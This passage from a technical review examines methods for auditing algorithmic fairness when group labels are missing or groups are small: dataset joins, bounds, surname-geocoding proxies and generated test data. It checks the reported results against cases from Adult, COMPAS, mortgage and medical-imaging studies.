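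The third model, latent naive Bayes, assigns each person to a hidden class and assumes that all the columns are unrelated among people of the same class. An algorithm alternately estimates how likely each record is to belong to each class and recalculates what each class looks like, until the results settle. One class might have high savings and few members of b. Savings and group would then be related even within an occupation, which the other two models do not allow. But no record contains both savings and group, so the data are not enough to confirm how strong that relation is. With enough classes, the model could fit the bank and census data perfectly at any disparity from −90 to +10 points.

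If the bank's file also includes who repaid, the joined rows have outcome labels, so the tester can compute equal opportunity and average odds differences. The first two models then assume that repayment, like savings, is unrelated to group within each occupation.

### Results on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit

Ramineni and colleagues tested the method on datasets that do have group labels. They set aside 30% of each as real test data and split the rest by column into an "external" file, with the protected attributes and other demographic details, and an "internal" file with everything else. One overlap variable appeared in both. They trained a decision tree on the internal file, then measured its disparities on the real test data and on the joined data, averaging over 1,000 random resamples. They made 18 joined datasets in total, using three models and two choices of overlap variable for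 each of three original datasets.

The table gives the absolute error in the disparate impact ratio. The last column is a baseline that draws every variable independently, as a generator given only a schema would. The table omits marginal preservation, which is nearly redundant here. Both files came from the same people, so the first two models coincide, and any difference between their scores is due to chance. Those differences reach 0.018, so the smallest errors in the table may partly reflect chance.

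| Dataset and attribute | Overlap variable | Independence given overlap | Latent naive Bayes | All columns independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | relationship | 0.006 | 0.154 | 0.669 |
| Adult, sex | marital status | 0.030 | 0.162 | 0.669 |
| Adult, race | relationship | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.390 |
| Adult, race | marital status | 0.137 | 0.063 | 0.390 |
| COMPAS, race | risk score | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.211 |
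| COMPAS, race | violence score | 0.046 | 0.010 | 0.211 |
| COMPAS, sex | risk score | 0.079 | 0.032 | 0.138 |
| COMPAS, sex | violence score | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.138 |
| German Credit, sex | property | 0.020 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| German Credit, sex | housing | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.024 |
| German Credit, age | property | 0.216 | 0.170 | 0.195 |
| German Credit, age | housing | 0.178 | 0.190 | 0.195 |

The baseline column also shows roughly how much disparity existed. Like other random inputs, the baseline data give a ratio close to 1, so their error is about the distance between the true ratio and 1. On Adult, the true ratio for sex must have been about 0.33, and the join through "relationship" came within 0.01 of it. For race, the join recovered about two thirds of the disparity. On COMPAS, joining recovered nearly all of the racial disparity when the datasets overlapped on the risk score.

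The results for German Credit are less convincing. There was hardly any disparity by sex, so small errors were easy to achieve, and most were still larger than the baseline's. The disparity by age was about 0.2, and the joined data showed almost none of it. Ramineni and colleagues write that their data still beat the baselines for age, but this holds only for some combinations of model and overlap variable. Joining through property, for instance, gave an error of 0.216 under independence, which is worse than ignoring every relation in the data. The ratio measured on real data could also easily be off by 0.15, because only 19% of the roughly 300 people in the test set, or about 57, are aged 25 or under.

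The latent model also did badly for sex on the Adult dataset. Its average odds difference was off by almost 7 points, no better than the baseline, and its equal opportunity difference was off by 13 to 15 points, about twice the baseline's error. Yet it was the best of the three models on race. A tester without labels could not tell which model to trust for which attribute.

CTGAN, a generator that could learn from the complete records, did much worse than the joins on COMPAS, with errors of 0.212 for race and 0.351 for sex, but on Adult its error for race was only 0.003. So having the complete data doesn't guarantee a better test set, at least with the default settings that Ramineni and colleagues used.

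### Whether the overlap variables made the task easy

The best results came from overlap variables that a real tester is unlikely to have. In the raw Adult data, the "relationship" column includes the values "husband" and "wife", which reveal the sex of nearly half the people. Ramineni and colleagues partly addressed this by recoding the column to "spouse" and "non-spouse". But Adult has about nine husbands for every wife, so a "spouse" is still a man about 90% of the time.

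Being a spouse is also among the strongest predictors of high income in Adult, so a decision tree is likely to rely on it heavily. This helps the join at least as much as the link with sex does, because if the overlap determines most of the decisions, little variation in them is left to covary with group. Marital status, recoded to "married" and "other", picks out almost the same people as "spouse" and "non-spouse", so the two Adult splits are nearly the same test. Race is a better test on this dataset because marriage reveals much less about it, and the errors were larger for race.

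For COMPAS, the variable the two datasets share is a risk score, which summarizes much of the information the decision tree uses to predict reoffending. No census lists people's risk scores. A table of scores by race could exist only if someone had already recorded the defendants' race, and a tester would then do better to ask for those records.

A census might contain property and housing, the overlap variables for German Credit, but the joins that used them performed worst. German Credit is too small for this result to be conclusive, but it matches what the covariance formula predicts. Ramineni and colleagues tried six overlap variables, but not occupation, the one in their own bank example.

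Splitting one dataset by column also avoids a difficulty that any real join would face, because the two files describe the same people, at the same time, with the same categories. A real census covers all residents, not just loan applicants. If professionals in group b apply less often than professionals in group a, perhaps because they expect a refusal, group b might make up 20% of the bank's professional applicants but 30% of professionals in the census. The join would then draw every professional's group label at the wrong rate. Ramineni and colleagues list tests with real public data as future work.

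A tester can use several overlap variables at once, and the UK's Office for National Statistics lets users build their own tables from the 2021 census. Each extra variable either narrows the range of possible disparities or leaves it unchanged. It usually improves the single estimate too, but can make it worse if errors that used to cancel no longer do.

### Bounds instead of a single estimate

A more cautious tester reports the whole range. Before Ramineni and colleagues ran their experiments, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) had proved that if both decisions and both groups occur at even one overlap value (strictly, at values that a positive share of people have), the two datasets cannot determine the statistical parity difference, even with infinitely many records. The tester can determine it if the overlap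 perfectly predicts either the group or the decision, or by assuming that group and decision are unrelated once the overlap is known. Kallus and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic for most overlaps that testers can get.

They also give a formula for the range. For people with overlap value z, let r be the approval rate and s the share who belong to b. The share who are both approved and in b then satisfies

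$$\max(0,\; r + s - 1) \;\le\; P(\hat{Y}=1, G=b \mid z) \;\le\; \min(r, s)$$

For professionals, r = 0.7 and s = 0.3, so the share lies between 0 and 0.3. For manual workers, it lies between 0 and 0.2. Averaging these bounds over the two occupations and dividing by 0.5, the fraction of applicants in b, gives an approval rate for b between 0% and 50%, which again gives the range of −90 to +10 points. This range is as tight as possible because every value in it occurs in some population consistent with both datasets.

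Kallus and colleagues first tested this on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, with county, income or both as the overlap. They treated 14,903 applications as the lender's file and the full set as the public one. Every range contained both the true gap in approval rates and zero, so the data could not show which group was worse off. They then assumed that the link between decision and group changes only gradually as income rises. This narrowed the income-only range enough to suggest that white applicants did about as well as Black applicants or better, but not enough to show how much better.

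The second case was more encouraging. A model recommended high or low doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,891 patients, and the overlap included gene variants that predict both the right dose and the patient's race. The range for Asian patients lay entirely on one side of zero, so among patients who needed a high dose, the model recommended it less often for Asian patients than for others. The comparison between white and Black patients remained unclear. Overlap variables this informative are rare outside medicine.

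In their second paper, from August 2025, Ramineni and colleagues compute such ranges by listing the possible populations. With three yes-or-no variables, such as savings, occupation and group, a population is a set of eight probabilities. The two datasets and the rules of probability impose six separate equations, which leaves two numbers free. In the loan example, these are how many professionals from b have high savings (0 to 300) and how many manual workers from b do (0 to 200). The researchers try 100 values of each, for up to 10,000 populations, compute the disparity in every one, and report the lowest, the highest and the average.

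The test used 1,000 random populations, each with a random model to audit. Each population had 25 versions of the two datasets, one consistent and 24 with mismatches between them, for 25,000 scenarios in total. The range contained the true disparity in every scenario. Its average width was 0.569, or about 57 percentage points, for the statistical parity difference and 1.8 for the disparate impact ratio.

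When the datasets are consistent, the true value must fall inside the range, to within the grid's resolution, so this result mainly confirms that the program works. The mismatched cases are more informative. In those cases, the method keeps the census's figures for occupation and group, and takes from the bank only how savings vary within each occupation. It can therefore handle a bank with a larger share of professionals than the census, but its answer describes the census population. If only 20% of the people in the census are professionals, the independence estimate for that population is about −14 points, compared with −20 for the bank's own applicants. A bank that wants to know about its own applicants should keep its own mix of occupations.

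Ramineni and colleagues also recommend using the average over the range to estimate the true value. Its mean error was −0.002 for the statistical parity difference and −0.010 for the disparate impact ratio, which they take as evidence that the estimate is reasonably accurate. The spread of the errors is more informative, at 0.151 for the difference and 0.410 for the ratio. An estimate that is typically off by 15 points is not much use for detecting a disparity of 30. The mean error is close to zero largely because of how they built the test. If random populations favour neither group, errors in the two directions cancel, and a tester who always guessed zero would also have a mean error near zero. In real populations, the disparity within an occupation may well favour the same group as the disparity between occupations, in which case the errors would not cancel.

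In the loan example, averaging over the range gives its midpoint, −40 points. This is as far below the true value as the independence estimate of −20 is above it. Averaging this way assumes that every possible split of the high savers is equally likely, and there is no particular reason to believe that.

The listing method also quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. With five yes-or-no variables instead of three, one of them shared, there are 18 free numbers and 10³⁶ populations to try. When testing for statistical parity, a tester can avoid this search if the model always gives the same answer to the same input. The tester can run the model on the bank's records, replace all the private columns with the decision, and apply the formula from Kallus and colleagues. The formula uses only the approval rate and the group shares at each overlap value, however many columns the bank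 has.

Bounds alone are sometimes enough to determine whether a model meets a fairness threshold. For a model trained on Adult, reduced to capital gains and marital status, every possible disparate impact ratio for sex was below the usual threshold of 0.8, so no assumption about the missing link could have brought it above. Marital status was again the variable the datasets shared, with the same advantages as before.

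### Surname and address as the overlap

US lenders, health researchers and regulators have long used a join of this kind, with surname and address as the overlap variables. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It treats surname and address as proxies, meaning clues from which a tester infers the group, and combines them with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}, \text{area}) \;\propto\; P(\text{surname} \mid \text{race})\; P(\text{race} \mid \text{area})$$

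Suppose 4 in 1,000 members of group b have a certain surname, compared with 1 in 1,000 members of group a, and a person with that surname lives in an area that is 80% group a and 20% group b. The weights are 0.001 × 0.8 for a and 0.004 × 0.2 for b, which are equal, so the person has a 50% chance of belonging to each group.

The rule assumes that surname and area are unrelated within a racial group. This assumption fails if, say, Vietnamese and Indian families, whom the census tables put in one category, live in different areas. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) identifies two more problems, both in the source data: the census often undercounts minorities, and its surname files leave out many minority surnames because they are too rare.

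The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally Bank that ended in a $98 million settlement. Critics objected that the method exaggerated disparities, and studies of mortgage data, where lenders record race, found that it did. Chen and colleagues set out to explain why, and the explanation depends on how the tester uses BISG's probabilities.

A common practice is to set a cutoff, assign everyone above it to a group and drop the rest. In the loan example, with occupation as the only clue and a cutoff of 50%, every professional is assigned to a and every manual worker to b. The measured difference is 20% − 70%, or −50 points, a much larger gap than the true −30. The gap is too large because professionals in b, who are approved fairly often, are counted in a, while manual workers in a, who are mostly refused, are counted in b. With a cutoff of 80%, the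 tester could not classify anyone.

Chen and colleagues propose instead to count each person partly in each group. A professional counts as 0.7 of a person in a and 0.3 of a person in b. This weighted estimate gives −20 points, the same as the join, because marginal preservation draws each record's group at random with these same probabilities. On average, its artificial test set therefore yields the weighted estimate. The generated rows are convenient for tools that expect a complete table, but they add no information about the disparity beyond what the weights contain, and the random draws add some noise.

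Chen and colleagues compared the two estimates on about 17 million mortgage applications, inferring race only from the racial make-up of each applicant's neighborhood (census tract). The cutoff exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while the weights understated them. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the error. It left 63% of applicants unclassified, up from 6.5%, and the Black and Hispanic applicants who remained lived in the most segregated tracts, where their groups' approval rates were lower than elsewhere. A lower cutoff had a smaller error only because two opposite errors happened to offset each other, so Chen and colleagues warn against relying on this. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who live in more mixed areas, the cutoff could exaggerate or understate the gap.

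The weighted estimate has only one source of error, the covariance within each area. It understated the mortgage gaps because white applicants were approved more often than their Black and Hispanic neighbours. If a lender favours b within each area, the same estimate exaggerates b's disadvantage. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a lender approves 70% of a and 80% of b in a rich neighbourhood that is mostly a, and 20% of a and 30% of b in a poor one that is mostly b. The true gap is 10 points against b, but the weighted estimate would be 18 points and the cutoff estimate is 46. A tester who knows which group the lender favours within each area can tell whether the weighted estimate is too high or too low, but learning this is a large part of the reason for testing.

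### Other assumptions, and a few real labels

Another estimator fits a straight line to people's decisions plotted against their probability of being in b. The slope is the predicted change in approval between an area with no members of b and one with only members of b. This estimate is exactly right if, among people of the same race, the probability is unrelated to the decision. That condition fails badly when the probability is based on occupation, because professionals save more than manual workers in both groups. In the loan example, the line falls from 70% approval where b's share is 30% to 20% approval where it is 70%. Its slope is therefore −125 points, which is impossible because approval rates can't differ by more than 100 points.

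In *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, McCartan and colleagues (2023) introduced the BIRDiE estimator, which assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. This kind of assumption suits surnames better than jobs or addresses. They tested BIRDiE on North Carolina voter files, where voters report their own race, and in one example it reduced the error by about 80% compared with an existing estimator that used the same BISG probabilities. They then applied it to US tax records, which do not include race, to estimate how use of the mortgage interest deduction differs by race.

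For credit decisions, *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) considers dropping the address and inferring race from surname alone. This predicts race less accurately but needs a weaker assumption, since an address is more likely than a surname to be related to creditworthiness. *ℓBISG* (2026), the most recent work on name-based inference, replaces the census's counts of surnames by race with lists of names typical of each group. It performed as well as standard BISG on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, and also predicted religious sect in Lebanon. The paper says BIRDiE's assumption is often more credible than the one behind the weights. That seems right for many outcomes, but names can also convey class, which the résumé experiments had to account for, and a lender's model is likely to respond to anything connected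 with wealth.

Elzayn, Black and colleagues, in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2024), prove that the true disparity lies between the weighted estimate and the slope if two covariances have the same sign. The first is between decision and group among people with the same probability, as in the formula for the join. The second is between decision and probability among people of the same group. Both are negative in the loan example, and the true disparity of −30 lies between −125 and −20, though −125 is useless as a lower bound. The result also covers gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

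To check the signs, the tester needs real group labels for a small part of the data. Elzayn and colleagues describe two ways organisations have obtained them. Meta began working with the survey company YouGov to ask users for their race, and researchers studying tax audits matched some taxpayers to voter registration records.

Elzayn and colleagues tested the method on a model that predicts voter turnout in six southern states, with 150,000 voters per state and race labels for 1,500 of them. Allowing for sampling error, their bounds always contained the true gap between Black and other voters, as did those of Kallus and colleagues. But the Kallus bounds consistently ran from about −50 to +50 points, while the new ones were 3.8 times narrower on average and nearly always showed which group had the higher rate. On COMPAS, where half of the 1,226 people had labels, the new bounds were 1.7 times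 narrower.

With 1,500 labels, however, a tester could measure the disparity directly on those 1,500 people. If a quarter of them were Black and the model predicted that a little over half of each group would vote, the 95% interval for the disparity would be about 12 points wide, compared with about 26 points for bounds 3.8 times narrower than 100 points. By this rough estimate, the labelled sample alone does better than the whole file with inferred race, if the sample is random. Elzayn and colleagues drew theirs at random, but a company that asks for volunteers gets labels only from the people who choose to answer.

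## Training generators to produce more cases from small groups

A tester may know everyone's group and still have only 30 people from group b. Joining the file to a census won't help, because the file already has group labels and needs more people from group b. Some researchers therefore train a conditional generator, a model that learns the patterns in real records and then produces new records with requested characteristics, such as 10,000 members of group b. The new records cannot contain more information than the original file, but they can give a better estimate than the 30 people alone because the generator also learns from everyone else in the file.

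### Borrowing from larger groups

Take the version of the loan example in which 80% of high savers and 40% of low savers would repay. In a file of 1,000 people with 30 from group b, the margin of error on b's true-positive rate was about 24 points, even with everyone's outcome recorded. But the rate depends on only two things: the share s of b's members who have high savings, and the repayment rates of high savers (r_H) and low savers (r_L):

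$$\text{TPR}_b = \frac{r_H\, s}{r_H\, s + r_L (1-s)}$$

The tester has to estimate s from the 30 members of b. But if savings predict repayment equally well in both groups, the tester can estimate r_H and r_L from all 1,000 records, which reduces the margin of error from 24 points to about 20.

In exchange, the tester risks bias. Suppose low savers in b actually repay 60% of the time. The true-positive rate is then 36%, but a tester who takes the repayment rates mostly from group a will still get about 46% on average, no matter how many rows they generate.

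In this example, a generator cannot borrow anything from group a to estimate the statistical parity difference, because b's approval rate is s. In a file with more columns, it could learn from a how savings vary with occupation and apply that to the occupations in b. This assumes that savings vary with occupation in the same way in both groups. The join through occupation relied on much the same assumption, and it fails in the same way here. In the earlier table of approvals, 74% of a's professionals and 27% of its manual workers have high savings. Applying those rates to b, where 30% are professionals, gives an approval rate of 41% instead of 30%. Borrowing reduces noise by assuming that the groups are alike in some respect, and if they differ in that respect, the test will miss part of the gap.

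Whether this is worth doing depends on the size of the group. With n real people and an approval rate p, the expected squared error of the direct estimate is p(1−p)/n. Suppose a generator's estimate is always off by an amount B but has no random error. It beats the real data when

$$n < \frac{p(1-p)}{B^2}$$

At a 30% approval rate, a generator that is off by 5 points gives a more accurate estimate than the real sample when the group has fewer than 84 people. That threshold falls to 21 people if the generator is off by 10 points and rises to 525 if it is off by 2. Real generators also have random error, since they learn about b partly from the same few people, so the actual thresholds are lower.

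### Model-based estimates

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) simulated scores for small groups, but not new people, using information from related groups. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the score a medical system will give a person from their sex, race, age band, true outcome and a few health measurements. For a small group, such as Black men aged 39 to 52, the model also uses data from other Black men and from other men of that age. They then simulated many scores for the group and computed the usual measures from them, including the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it.

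Miller and colleagues simulated 5 million people from US health statistics, and six artificial systems that scored their heart risk, so that they would know the right answers. They applied the estimators to a sample of 10,000 people or fewer. For all six systems, at least one version of the method was more accurate on average than the direct estimate, and accuracy improved most for the smallest groups. The pattern was similar for a real model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, which they tested using samples of 5,000 from a full file of 96,229 admissions.

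One version of the method added up separate effects for race, age and sex. When the system's scores depended on combinations of these, that version estimated the AUC much less accurately than the direct method, even for some of the larger groups. Users can often detect this problem by checking how well the model predicts held-out scores. If a smoothed version of the group's own scores predicts them better, Miller and colleagues advise revising the model or returning to the direct estimate. Their confidence intervals were also slightly too narrow. They also warn that sharing information across groups makes the estimates depend on one another, which can complicate measuring the gap between groups.

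### 3S Testing

van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, replaced the model of scores with a generator of whole records. Later work on generated test sets for small groups builds on their method, 3S Testing, which has four steps:

1. Train a conditional generator on the real test set, small groups included.
2. Generate as many records for each group as the largest group has in the real test set.
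3. Run the model on the generated records and compare its predictions with the generated outcome labels.
4. Repeat the process with several generators, each trained from a different random starting point, and use the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

The generator is CTGAN, which Ramineni and colleagues also tried. It consists of two neural networks trained against each other: one produces rows, and the other classifies rows as real or generated. Unlike AITEST, CTGAN learns from all the columns together. It also produces outcome labels, so a tester can compute equal opportunity difference. However, any mistake in how it links outcomes to people affects the result.

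van Breugel and colleagues tested the method on five medical and financial datasets. For Adult, they used 8,400 records to train an income model, 2,100 as the real test set and 19,600 as the reference set. Two of the five racial groups make up about 1% of the records each, or roughly 20 people in the test set. The measure was accuracy, the share of correct predictions. For small groups, the generated data came closer to the reference than either the real test set or the model-based estimates of Miller and colleagues. For intersections of two attributes on Adult, the average error was 11.9 points with generated data and 20.3 with real data.

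The figure of 20.3 points is suspiciously high. Van Breugel and colleagues counted only intersections with at least 100 people, and in a group of 100, chance alone produces a typical error of at most 4 points. Small group size therefore can't account for most of the 20 points.

A supplementary experiment with seven types of model shows a similar oddity. The largest racial group had about 1,800 people in the test set, so estimates from the real data should be off by no more than about a point. They were off by about 1 point for five of the models but by 9 and 10 points for the other two, a random forest and a bagging classifier. Both tend to fit their training records almost perfectly, so one possible cause of the large errors is that some training records ended up in the test or reference data. The main comparison of racial groups also used a random forest, so it may exaggerate the weakness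 of real data.

The five unaffected models are a better guide. The table shows the error in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over those five.

| Share of records | People in the test set | Real test data | Generated data | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | about 1,800 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| 9% | about 190 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 3% | about 60 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1% | about 20 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
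| 1% | about 20 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Real data worked better in the two larger groups, and generated data worked better in the three smaller ones. Combining them helped mainly in the largest group, because in the small groups the generated rows far outnumber the real ones. The generator had an advantage in this experiment, though, because it learned from the 8,400 training records, four times as many as in the test set.

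When van Breugel and colleagues trained CTGAN on the test set, as the method prescribes, the error was 0.3 points for the largest group and between 1 and 3 points for the three smallest. The error was 17.6 points for the 9% group, which must be Adult's Black respondents, given its size. The real test set contains about 190 of them, enough to estimate accuracy to within about 3 points. The 17.6-point error varied by only 0.3 points, so the generators produced nearly the same wrong estimate. Step 4 of the method would not detect this because it checks only for disagreement between generators.

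Two other kinds of generator had errors of 16 to 38 points in every group. Van Breugel and colleagues chose between generators by measuring how closely each one's rows matched real rows they had held back, and this did pick out CTGAN as the best. But the measure covers the whole dataset, so a generator can score well even when it is badly wrong for one group.

On average over the five datasets, the intervals from 5 or 10 generators were narrower than those from resampling the real test set and contained the reference value more often. In groups with fewer than ten people, the generators' intervals spanned 10 to 20 points, and van Breugel and colleagues recommend collecting more data for groups this small.

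They also measured disparity between men and women within each racial group, using the disparate impact ratio and the equalised-odds ratio. The equalised-odds ratio is the smaller of two ratios between the sexes, one for true-positive rates and one for false-positive rates. Generated data again came closer to the reference for minority groups. This result is the most relevant to group fairness, but it too comes from a random forest.

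3S Testing can also help when the real records describe the wrong population. van Breugel and colleagues trained a generator on American prostate cancer patients and used it to predict how accurate several models would be on British patients. They drew a few characteristics, such as age, from the British data and had the generator fill in the rest. The predicted accuracy was off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 25.8 when they used the American test set. The method assumes that patients who share the known characteristics are otherwise alike in both countries, which was not true when only one characteristic was known.

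### Later work on patient records

Generators can also get the make-up of groups wrong. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compares three generators trained on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, and each produced a different mix of subgroups. CTGAN generated too few white patients who survived, especially older women. A tester can correct the size of a group by requesting the right number of people, but if the generator produces too few survivors within the group, the accuracy and rate of favourable decisions measured for the group can still be wrong.

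Generators can also memorise. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a review, they overfit under-represented groups more than others. When this happens, the generated members of b are near-copies of the 30 real ones, much like the rows that TestSGD makes by changing one field. The review also describes research on treating generated data as real. The resulting confidence intervals were badly miscalibrated because the standard formulas ignore uncertainty in the generator.

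Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series*, generated the first 24 hours of measurements for intensive-care patients in 32 combinations of age, sex and ethnicity. They used these patients to test models that predict death or a stay of more than three days. Within each combination, 80% of the real patients served as the reference and the other 20% as the small test set a hospital might have. Their best generator was a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data in small steps. Compared with the small real test sets, it reduced the average error in AUC by 33% to 43%, depending on the dataset and the prediction task. It was closer to the reference in 72% to 84% of the combinations, while two weaker generators managed only 44% to 72%. (All these percentages are multiples of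 4, which suggests that only 25 of the 32 combinations had enough patients to count.)

Ibrahim and colleagues trained the generator on data that included all the reference patients. The generator may therefore have matched the reference partly by reproducing those patients, including whatever was unusual about them.

The study also shows that a generator can be good enough for training a model but not for testing one. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a model on patients from one of the weaker generators, and its AUC on real patients was only 0.003 lower than that of a model trained on real data. When they tested a model on that generator's patients, the AUC was off by 0.019. They attribute this to generators smoothing out rare cases, since a model can adapt to the smoother data during training but not afterward.

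### The chest-CT study

In July 2026, the same team reported an audit of a model that detects COVID-19 in slices from chest CT scans (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026, *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*). They retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general image generator, on real slices, each paired with a short text giving the patient's age, sex and diagnosis. They then generated 71,037 slices with the same mix of patients as a real reference set of that size. A real test set of 16,761 slices represented the data a hospital might have. They compared the generated, reference and test sets on ten groups defined by sex and age, using five versions of the detection model and five generated sets.

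Ibrahim and colleagues' main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions agree perfectly with true diagnoses and 0 when they are no better than chance. They could rank seven of the ten groups. The generated slices ranked the seven in the same order as the reference set, a rank correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.61 for the small real test set. The result was similar for recall, the share of COVID-19 cases that the model detects. For the area under the precision-recall curve, however, the generated slices had a rank correlation of only 0.43.

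A correct ranking does not show how large the gaps are. The results for gap size depended on how many slices of each group the small real test set contained. The table shows the average error in the Matthews coefficient.

| Slices of the group in the small real test set | Real test data | Generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | 0.183 | 0.081 |
| 1,500 or more | 0.070 | 0.178 |

Many of these slices come from the same scan. The small real test set has 187 patients with about 90 slices each, so 1,500 slices represent only about 17 people. For women under 20 and women over 80, the set has fewer than 200 slices, possibly from as few as two or three patients. It is not surprising that generated data do better than real data from so few people.

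The generated slices also had an unfair advantage over the small real test set, because the reference set overlaps with the generator's training data. Ibrahim and colleagues trained the generator on 62,829 slices. They then added 24,969 slices, chosen to include more patients from small groups, and divided the total by patient into the reference set and the small test set. Even if all 24,969 extra slices went into the reference set, the other 46,068, or 65% of it, came from the generator's training data. A proportional split would make it about 72%. The small test set shares no patients with the reference set, so some of the generated data's closer agreement with the reference set may be due to memorised patients.

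The generator also learned from almost four times as many real slices as the small test set contains. Ibrahim and colleagues had not trained the audited model on those slices, so a hospital that had them could use them directly as test data. A hospital with only 16,761 slices would have to train its generator on those. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test that situation, but van Breugel and colleagues did in their main experiments.

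The group labels of the generated slices are also uncertain. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a separate model to recognise the patient's age group, and it identified the requested group in 33% to 37% of generated slices, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five groups. For sex, the figure was about 85%. Age may be hard to judge from any single slice, real or generated. But if slices generated for women under 20 do not look like real slices from that group, the audit will not show how the model being audited performs on them.

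### CompDiff

The team's other 2026 study, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues), avoids the overlap. It generated chest X-rays for combinations of age, sex and race. The main training set has 62,094 images, but the rarest combinations have 47 to 92 images each, taken from 26 to 48 patients. Two existing generators, RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion, take the patient's age, sex and race in the same text that describes the medical findings. FairDiffusion also adjusts how much weight each demographic group gets during training.

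CompDiff separates the demographics from the medical text. It encodes age as a number, and sex and race as categories, then combines them into four tokens, one for each attribute and one for the combination. These tokens are inputs that guide the image generator. During training, small additional networks have to recover the patient's age, sex and race from the tokens, so that this information isn't lost. To generate an X-ray of an Asian woman over 80, CompDiff can then combine what it learned from other images about old age, women and Asian patients. Like the borrowing in the loan example, this depends on the attributes combining in the rare group much as they do elsewhere.

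The separate tokens appear essential. When Ibrahim and colleagues removed the networks that recover the attributes, a classifier recognised the requested sex in only 51% of the generated images, no better than chance. Merging the three attributes into a single code had the same effect.

They also removed the eight rarest combinations from the training data, and in a second experiment the eight next rarest, then had the generators produce images of the missing combinations. For all 16 combinations, CompDiff's images were on average closest to real ones, as measured by a distance computed from features that a radiology model extracts. Two radiologists, who did not know where the images came from, rated the realism of CompDiff's images at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 4.13 for FairDiffusion's and 4.92 for real X-rays. These results are encouraging, but testing a diagnostic model on realistic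 images can still give the wrong error rate.

For the audit of rare combinations, Ibrahim and colleagues retrained all three generators on 31,694 images. They kept a separate reference set of 28,174 images, which they did not use to train or select the generators or to train the audited model. They measured AUC, averaged over 14 diagnostic labels. They divided the 27 combinations with enough data by size into three sets of nine.

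| Combinations | Real test data | CompDiff | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rarest | 0.074 | 0.023 | CompDiff |
| Nine commonest | 0.010 | 0.038 | Real test data |

In the middle nine, FairDiffusion had the lowest error, at 0.016, compared with 0.028 for CompDiff.

The small real test set had only 6 to 47 images for each of the nine rarest combinations. For Asian women aged 60 to 80, the reference AUC, from 211 images, was 0.783. The small real test set gave 0.878 from 51 images, and CompDiff gave 0.777.

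For the rarest combinations, even the reference values are imprecise, with 95% intervals 0.095 wide on average. The three generators' results there (0.023, 0.030 and 0.037) are therefore too close to show which is best, though all three did much better than the small real test set. CompDiff's intervals were 0.110 wide, compared with 0.167 for the real test set, but they reflect only the number of generated images. Generating more images would narrow them without making CompDiff more accurate.

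AUC can also miss errors that affect group measures. It depends only on whether the model gives sick patients higher scores than healthy ones, so it stays the same if the generated images shift every score up or down by the same amount. The group measures in the loan example depend on decisions, which change when the scores shift. In a separate audit of the whole test set, Ibrahim and colleagues measured underdiagnosis, the share of X-rays showing disease that the model classifies as having no finding. CompDiff's estimate was off by 0.097, almost 10 percentage points, even though its AUC over eight labels was off by only 0.010. The other two generators' underdiagnosis estimates were off by 0.235 and 0.284. If a generator's error were the same in every group, it would cancel when the tester compares groups, but the overall figure doesn't show whether it is.

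Each of these audits tested a single diagnostic model. The errors might differ for another model, or for the same model retrained from a different random start, and Ibrahim and colleagues say the audits need repeating with more training runs.

### When each source of data wins

In the experiments on Adult, CT slices and X-rays, generated data were more accurate than real data for small groups but less accurate for large ones, because only the real data became more accurate as groups got larger. CompDiff's error rose slightly, from 0.023 in the rarest combinations to 0.028 in the middle ones and 0.038 in the most common, while the error of the real data fell from 0.074 to 0.010. This is roughly what the formula at the start predicts for a generator with a fixed error.

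The crossover came at a group size somewhere between 60 and 190 people on Adult and at about 17 patients in the CT study. For CompDiff, it lies above 47 images, the size of the largest of the nine rarest groups. Each figure applies only to one generator and one measure, and Ibrahim and colleagues advise recalibrating the CT threshold for every new generator. A tester also cannot safely assume that a generator's error in a small group will be similar to its error in a large one. On Adult, CTGAN was off by 0.3 points for the largest racial group and by 17.6 points for the second largest.

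The CT study recommends using generated data to find the groups that need attention, then taking each group's result from whichever source, real or generated, is more accurate at that group's size. The first step is sensible, but the second is risky when the tester wants to measure the gap between two groups, because subtracting an estimate based on real data from one based on generated data leaves the generator's whole error in the difference.

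Most of this evidence is about a model's accuracy in each group. There is little evidence on approval rates beyond the disparate impact results of van Breugel and colleagues. Theory also gives less reason for optimism about approval rates, because the statistical parity difference depends on the differences between groups that borrowing tends to smooth over.

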